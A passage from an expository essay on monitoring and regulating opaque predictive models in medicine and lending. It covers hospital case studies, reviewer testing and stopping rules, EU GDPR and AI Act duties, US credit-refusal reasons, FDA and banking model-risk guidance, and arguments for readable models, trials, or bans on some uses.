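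An operator can guard against the problem by saving every intermediate output and comparing it with the agent's account. The operator can also change the tool's scores and rerun the agent to see whether its answer depends on them, as in the earlier test of written reasons.

Errors can also enter during training. Cai and colleagues describe systems in which a foundation model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. It also learns the foundation model's mistakes, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that either is right.

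### The same model in many institutions

When many institutions use one model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose two hospitals each miss 10% of the cases of a disease. If their errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both will miss the disease in a patient who has it. If both run the same model on the same scan, the chance is 10%, the same as if the patient had gone to only one hospital.

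Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez points out that clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how it performed overall. Because the hospitals used the same model, none of them could have exposed the problem just by comparing its alerts with another hospital's.

Sánchez also describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It used past spending to estimate how ill people were, but less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm overlooked many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation with data from one hospital, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to an industry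 estimate.

A model can make people's judgements more alike even when they keep the final say. In the COVID-19 study described above, physicians who used the algorithm disagreed with one another much less. This helps when the disagreement is random error, but it also removes dissent that might have revealed a fault in the algorithm.

Sharing a model has advantages too. Hospitals can pool their records to detect a rare failure sooner, and the developer can correct it for everyone at once. Someone has to collect the records for this to work, and it helps if a few institutions keep using a different method for comparison.

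### Preparing to disagree with the model, or stop using it

One common precaution is to have people record their own judgement before they see the prediction. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In a larger online experiment in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs, but they liked the most effective ones least.

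*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) also collected physicians' answers before and after AI advice. All of them answered in that order, so the trial can't show whether the order matters. Recording judgements first seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily better at spotting errors. It still shows how accurate people are without the model and whether the changes they make after its advice help. In a poorly understood domain, their first judgements may turn out to be little better than guesses.

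Operators can also keep checking the model against an independent source, such as the judgments of people who work without it, or a readable model like the one that exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia research. Disagreement is a reason to investigate, but agreement is weaker evidence if both sources learned from the same data.

To preserve human skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it, but they cite no trial of this approach. The Polish clinics at least show that alternating between days with and without AI is practical, and nobody would have seen the drop in detection without the AI-free days.

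Reviewing a random sample of cases in full can reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. The sample should include cases that the model did not flag, because the British screening readers did badly on those. It should also include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the model, since both may have been wrong. The Michigan evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model is good evidence for this kind of check, because it found failures that had gone unnoticed in daily use. A full review needs an outcome or an independent measurement to compare with, because agreement between two reviewers proves little if the second knows no more than the first.

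The operator can test reviewers by giving them practice cases with deliberately wrong predictions, much as Jabbour and colleagues did. If a reviewer catches 15 of 30 planted errors, the 95% interval for her true catch rate is about 31% to 69%. The operator should also include correct predictions to measure how often she wrongly rejects them.

Finally, the operator should decide in advance what result would make them stop using the model. Suppose a failure rate of 1% is acceptable but 3% is not. The operator could review 500 random cases and stop using the model if ten or more are failures. This rule would have about a 3% chance of wrongly stopping a model with a 1% failure rate, and about a 93% chance of stopping one with a 3% failure rate. These probabilities are calculated on the assumption that the cases are independent and that reviewers can recognise a failure. Sánchez suggests monitoring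 how often clinicians overrule a model as another warning sign, but says that this still needs testing.

A limit the operator sets before adopting a model is harder to explain away than one chosen after staff depend on it. But a hospital that has dismissed the people who previously did the work, or let their skills lapse, may keep using a failing model because it has no alternative. The operator should therefore switch the model off for planned periods and check that the fallback works.

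## Setting rules for models that cannot be inspected

Operators of opaque models have to answer to regulators, courts and the people their decisions affect. Privacy and consumer credit laws require operators to explain individual decisions, whereas medicines and banking regulators mostly want evidence that a model works. Lenders face both demands. Because they know a fair amount about why borrowers default, a rule that works badly in lending will probably work worse in a poorly understood domain.

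### Explaining a refusal in the EU

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to give a customer, called CK in court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

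CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It allows companies to make fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person only in some cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has consented. In those cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

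In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this phrase requires. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. A complex formula or a list of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't refuse on the grounds that its model is too complicated.

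The ruling doesn't ban opaque models, however. The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can produce for any model by running it on altered data.

CK also wanted to check that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. Dun & Bradstreet claimed the details were a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making such a claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This helps with an opaque model because an official with access could rerun it and test whether the stated reasons affect the score.

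These GDPR rights mainly concern decisions made without people. In 2023, the same court ruled that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so lenders can't avoid the rules by buying scores from another company. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive goes further for loans. From 20 November 2026, it lets borrowers request an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data.

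### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Article | Duty | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
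| 14 | Developers must design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Organisations using the system must explain its role in a decision and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Articles 13 and 14 start on 2 August 2028.

Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But it probably has little effect yet, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027.

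Private lenders may be able to avoid the Act for even longer. It will cover a high-risk system already in use on the start date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a developer that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling others of the same design. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a change of design, although a retrained model can reach different decisions about many people.

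Article 14 also assumes that a person with the right controls can tell when to use them. The experiments in which clinicians followed biased models give reason to doubt this, especially where reviewers have no theory of the domain. The 2026 amendments weaken the Act's training requirement. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

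### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. Under the official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address too briefly. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

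A lender must name a principal factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile". An applicant given this reason can check whether the lender has the right car on file, but has no obvious way to argue that the car's age shouldn't matter.

The CFPB accepts several ways to choose the main reasons, and they can give different answers. In this invented example, a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 70 to pass.

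| | Refused applicant | Average applicant just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Credit history | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Total | 55 | 70 | 85 |

The applicant lost the most points on length of residence when compared with people who barely passed, but on income when compared with all applicants. The lender may use either comparison, so it could give her either factor as the main reason for the same refusal.

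An opaque model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs a substitute such as SHAP. For a simple points score, SHAP can reproduce the comparison with all applicants exactly. For a model in which factors interact, SHAP values can be correct and still mislead the applicant about how a change would affect her score.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximations are. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The withdrawal didn't change the statute or the requirement for accurate reasons, so a lender that can't check its explanations still takes a legal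 risk.

Another way to challenge opaque models has since become weaker. A disparate impact test checks whether a policy that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. A statistician can look for such a disadvantage in data on applicants and decisions without understanding the model. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the CFPB removed this test from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the change in court.

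### Whether a refused applicant can contest the decision

Suppose an opaque model gives an applicant a 78% chance of repaying a loan, and the lender requires 80%. An EU lender might tell her which data it used and that she would have qualified with 200 euros more income a month. A US lender might list income, length of employment and recent credit applications as its reasons for refusing her.

Both answers give her some idea of what to change before she applies again. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls this recourse and distinguishes it from contesting a decision. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly, while someone who contests the decision says that the lender was wrong and should reverse it.

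They describe the lender's decision as

$$\hat d(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{approve}) & \text{if }\hat p(x)>\tau\\ 0\ (\text{refuse}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *p̂* is the model's estimate of her chance of repaying and *τ* is the cut-off. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid the loan, which nobody can observe in advance. It can also be wrong because the true chance of repayment among people with her data is above the cut-off, in which case the lender has broken its own standard.

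Explanations rarely show that either is the case. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that a loan applicant would have been approved with an extra 5 euros a month. She objects that almost identical people should get the same decision. Even if she is right, the mistake may be approving the slightly richer person. Any cut-off will also separate some very similar people, sometimes for good reason, as when a lender accepts an 18-year-old but not a 17-year-old.

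An explanation from LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would raise a loan applicant's chance of approval. This looks like an error, because larger loans are usually harder to repay. But even if the model's estimates are slightly wrong for people like her, the error may be too small to change her result.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between an explanation and a correct intuition shows at most that the model has an error somewhere near the applicant's data. Most models have errors somewhere, so this is a weak reason to reverse a decision. The proof also assumes the intuition is correct, but in a poorly understood domain, the applicant may have no reliable intuition to compare with the explanation.

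They identify three kinds of evidence that give better grounds for reversal. The first is a mistake in the applicant's data, such as a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the applicant can prove the mistake and the model approves her once the lender corrects it, the lender has to reverse the decision or question its own model. To find such mistakes, she needs to see her data and have the lender run the model with different values.

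She could also ask whether equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the lender trains 100 models on the same data, differing only in reasonable or arbitrary choices such as the random seed. If 70 refuse her and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is correct. In general, if the lender picks one of these models at random,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong decision})\ge\min(\text{share approving},\ \text{share refusing})$$

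This shows that the decision depended partly on chance, but not that the refusal was wrong. If she is below the cut-off, the 30 approvals are the mistakes. Agreement between the models wouldn't prove the refusal right either, since they could share an error. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a case, but a proven mistake in the data is a stronger reason to reverse the decision.

The third kind of evidence is relevant information the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating can show her professor earlier drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant can show the lender a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the lender's model has no input for the job contract, so a person must judge how much it matters. A loan officer can probably do this,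 but when a model predicts a child's school grades six years ahead, perhaps nobody knows which new facts should change the prediction.

The table compares what current law gives the applicant.

| What the applicant might need | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Her own data | Available on request | She can get a credit report the lender used, and dispute errors in it |
| The main factors | Usually part of the explanation | Required, but without how or why they counted |
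| What would have changed the result | May be enough as an explanation | Not required |
| A rerun of the model with corrected data | Unsettled | Not required |
| Whether equally good models disagree | Unsettled | Not required |
| A chance to submit new evidence to a person | Required for fully automated decisions | Not part of the notice rules |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR could cover the two unsettled items, since it requires companies to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of errors. They accept that this would be expensive for the lender, which would have to train several models and need staff to consider new evidence, and that it might reveal commercial secrets. But they argue that if a lender can't support a real challenge, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

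A human decision-maker can make a decision harder to contest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the applicant then also has to understand how that person used the model's recommendation. The US rules partly address this. If an applicant passes the automated score but a loan officer refuses her, the reasons the lender gives must come from what the officer reviewed.

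The refused applicant therefore has a fair chance of correcting a mistake in her records, and in the EU she can often put her case to a person. But she can almost never show that the model has learned a false pattern, because that would take data on many applicants, which probably only the lender or a regulator has.

### Rules that ask for evidence of performance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft framework in January 2025 for AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

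In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose, while the others stay in hospital for monitoring. Using the model is high-risk because it alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone. The company therefore has to plan and carry out demanding tests, document the results and judge whether the model is good enough for this use.

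If the evidence is too weak, the company may not have to abandon the model. It can test the model more thoroughly, add safeguards, change the modelling approach or give other evidence more influence on the decision. In the example, doctors might also require a normal blood test result before anyone goes home. The FDA asks for detailed information about how the company built and tested the model, partly because complex models are hard to follow, but it doesn't require an explanation of each prediction.

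US banking regulators took a similar approach in 2011, in guidance that shaped how banks manage their models. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, independent people with enough influence to get changes made. They expected banks to check that a model's design made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with outcomes.

The first of these checks is difficult for an opaque model in a poorly understood domain, because reviewers have no theory to judge the design by. When banks bought models from other companies without access to the code, the 2011 guidance allowed them to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and on comparisons with other models. They could also restrict the use of a model with known weaknesses. Regulators can revise or withdraw guidance quickly, as the CFPB did with its circular, so a bank should check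 which version is in force.

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, published its final guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models at federally regulated banks and insurers. Each institution must rate its models by risk, using factors such as how complex and autonomous they are and how they affect customers. Riskier models need closer review and monitoring. OSFI doesn't ban models that people can't explain, but an institution that chooses one should expect to do more work to justify it.

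All three regulators base the amount of evidence they require on how a model will be used, rather than judging it once for every purpose. None of them can use a general framework to identify which failures to look for. The company testing the drug model knows which reaction to watch for because that reaction appeared in earlier trials. If nobody knew what harm the drug could cause, the company could follow every step and still test for the wrong thing.

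### Requiring readable models

Rudin, who argues for using readable models from the start, has proposed banning opaque models for some high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule that would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

Supporters of readable models see explanations as an inferior substitute for a calculation that people can check. Such models would solve some of the applicant's problems. With a points score, she could confirm every input, recalculate her total and see exactly what a correction would change. The lender's stated reasons would also be accurate, though it could still choose which comparison to use.

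The drawbacks of using a readable model are small when it predicts as well as the opaque one. The developer has to spend time looking for it and may lose the commercial value of a secret model. Applicants may also learn to manipulate a published score, for instance by opening accounts they don't need.

A strict ban on opaque models would do much more harm in fields where they are clearly more accurate. Even for ordinary tabular data, the regulator has to decide how small a difference in accuracy can be ignored. If a lender handles a million applications a year, a model that is half a percentage point less accurate makes 5,000 more wrong decisions.

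A regulator without a domain theory could still enforce Rudin's rule, because it can compare two models on held-out records. It would be much less able to spot a dangerous rule that a model had learned, the way doctors spotted the asthma rule in the pneumonia research. The case for the milder version of Rudin's rule is strong in almost every high-stakes use, because that version is easy to follow and gives the regulator useful information even when no readable model performs best.

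### Requiring explanations

Supporters of a right to explanation think that someone who loses a loan or a job deserves a reason. They also hope that explanations will help her correct mistakes, improve her position and exercise her other rights. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB cited US courts' further argument that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate.

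These benefits depend partly on how well the lender understands its own model. A loan officer who refuses someone because of her race has to lie about the reason, which may deter him. A lender with an opaque model may not know that the model uses race indirectly, so the lender can send a harmless-looking explanation without lying.

Explanations are inexpensive to produce, since software can generate them automatically, but the false confidence they can create is a larger problem. Günther and colleagues proved that, for complex models, common kinds of explanation for one person's result may rule out nothing about how the model treats other people. Developers can also choose among many explanations, so a rule that requires one may reward them for finding the most reassuring.

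A regulator without a theory of the domain can test whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model made a decision, but not whether the factor cited is a good reason for it. The regulator would achieve more by requiring lenders to show applicants their personal data, rerun the model with corrected values, and provide a review by someone with the authority to reverse the decision. These measures help applicants prove certain mistakes without anyone having to understand the whole model.

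### Requiring trials and monitoring

London's argument for relying on well-tested treatments leads to a different policy, under which operators must show that using a model improves outcomes. Supporters point out that a trial can detect harm that no explanation would reveal. They would accept an opaque model that saved more lives than a readable one.

Trials are slow and expensive, and they expose some people to whichever option turns out to be worse. Large companies can afford them more easily than small ones, so the policy may also reduce competition. In some domains, the important outcomes take decades to appear.

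Lending also has what statisticians call the selective labels problem. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly rejects everyone who has recently moved house, the repayment records of approved customers won't show the mistake. Ordinary monitoring will therefore miss the errors that refused applicants most want to contest.

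The lender can measure these errors by approving a few refused applicants at random. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people a year and lends to 200 of them anyway, and 60 of the 200 default. The default rate among refused applicants is then probably between 24% and 37%. If a default costs 3,000 euros and a repaid loan earns 400, the experiment costs

$$60\times3{,}000-140\times400=124{,}000\ \text{euros}$$

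With these figures, lending breaks even at a default rate of about 12%, so the refusals were commercially justified on average. Some groups of refused applicants may still have been good risks, and a sample of 200 might be too small to find them. The experiment also gives loans to many people who can't repay them, which can harm both borrower and lender. A regulator might therefore limit it to small loans or to applicants just below the cut-off.

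This policy depends less on the regulator's knowledge of the domain than the other policies that allow opaque models, because random assignment doesn't require a theory of how the domain works. The regulator still has to decide which outcomes to measure, how long to wait and which groups to examine separately. For example, a trial that measured only the lender's profits would miss the harm to borrowers who fell into debt.

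### Barring some uses

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan question whether some models should be used at all. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about them. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, an applicant will do well in a job, or a child is at risk of abuse. Their argument doesn't cover models that predict storms or detect existing tumours.

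They make seven objections:

1. An accurate prediction doesn't show which decision would lead to a better outcome.
2. Developers often predict something they can measure instead of what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes.
3. The people in the training data often differ from those the model will judge.
4. Many events in people's lives are hard to predict with any method.
5. Performance can differ between groups in ways that changing the algorithm won't fix.
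6. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions removes much of the efficiency that justified automation.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score, which makes the score less meaningful.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight important applications to study in detail. They found that the objections applied to all eight and that developers could not easily avoid them by redesigning the system. Developers usually defend these models as accurate, fair and efficient, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail by those standards. They think developers should have to prove that a use isn't harmful before anyone adopts it.

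The fourth objection is especially important where there is no domain theory. In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, neither explanations nor readable models would have made the predictions accurate enough for decisions about individual children.

The main risk of banning opaque models is that people may replace them with something worse. Judges also predict whether defendants will reoffend, and their reasoning can be as hard to examine as an algorithm's. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that an algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. These figures came from a simulation, and judges might not follow the algorithm's advice. Even so, they show why a regulator should compare a model with the current way of making decisions, not with a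 perfect one.

Existing bans are narrow. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It still allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

A ban is fairly easy to enforce without a domain theory, since officials only have to establish what a system is for. Choosing what to ban is harder. A regulator could run a prediction contest like Fragile Families to test whether anyone can predict the outcome well, although good predictions would leave the other six objections unanswered.

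For scarce benefits, a lottery is sometimes better than either a model or a judge. If 2,000 children qualify for a mentoring programme with 500 places, drawing names gives each of them the same chance. It also creates a randomised comparison, which the agency needs to find out whether mentoring works, and for whom. A lottery would not be acceptable for deciding whom to jail or which children to take from their parents. For those decisions, a regulator that doesn't understand the domain can still put the burden of proof on the operator. It can refuse permission until the operator has shown that its model beats both a readable model and current practice on outcomes that matter to the people affected, and has given them a way to get mistakes corrected.
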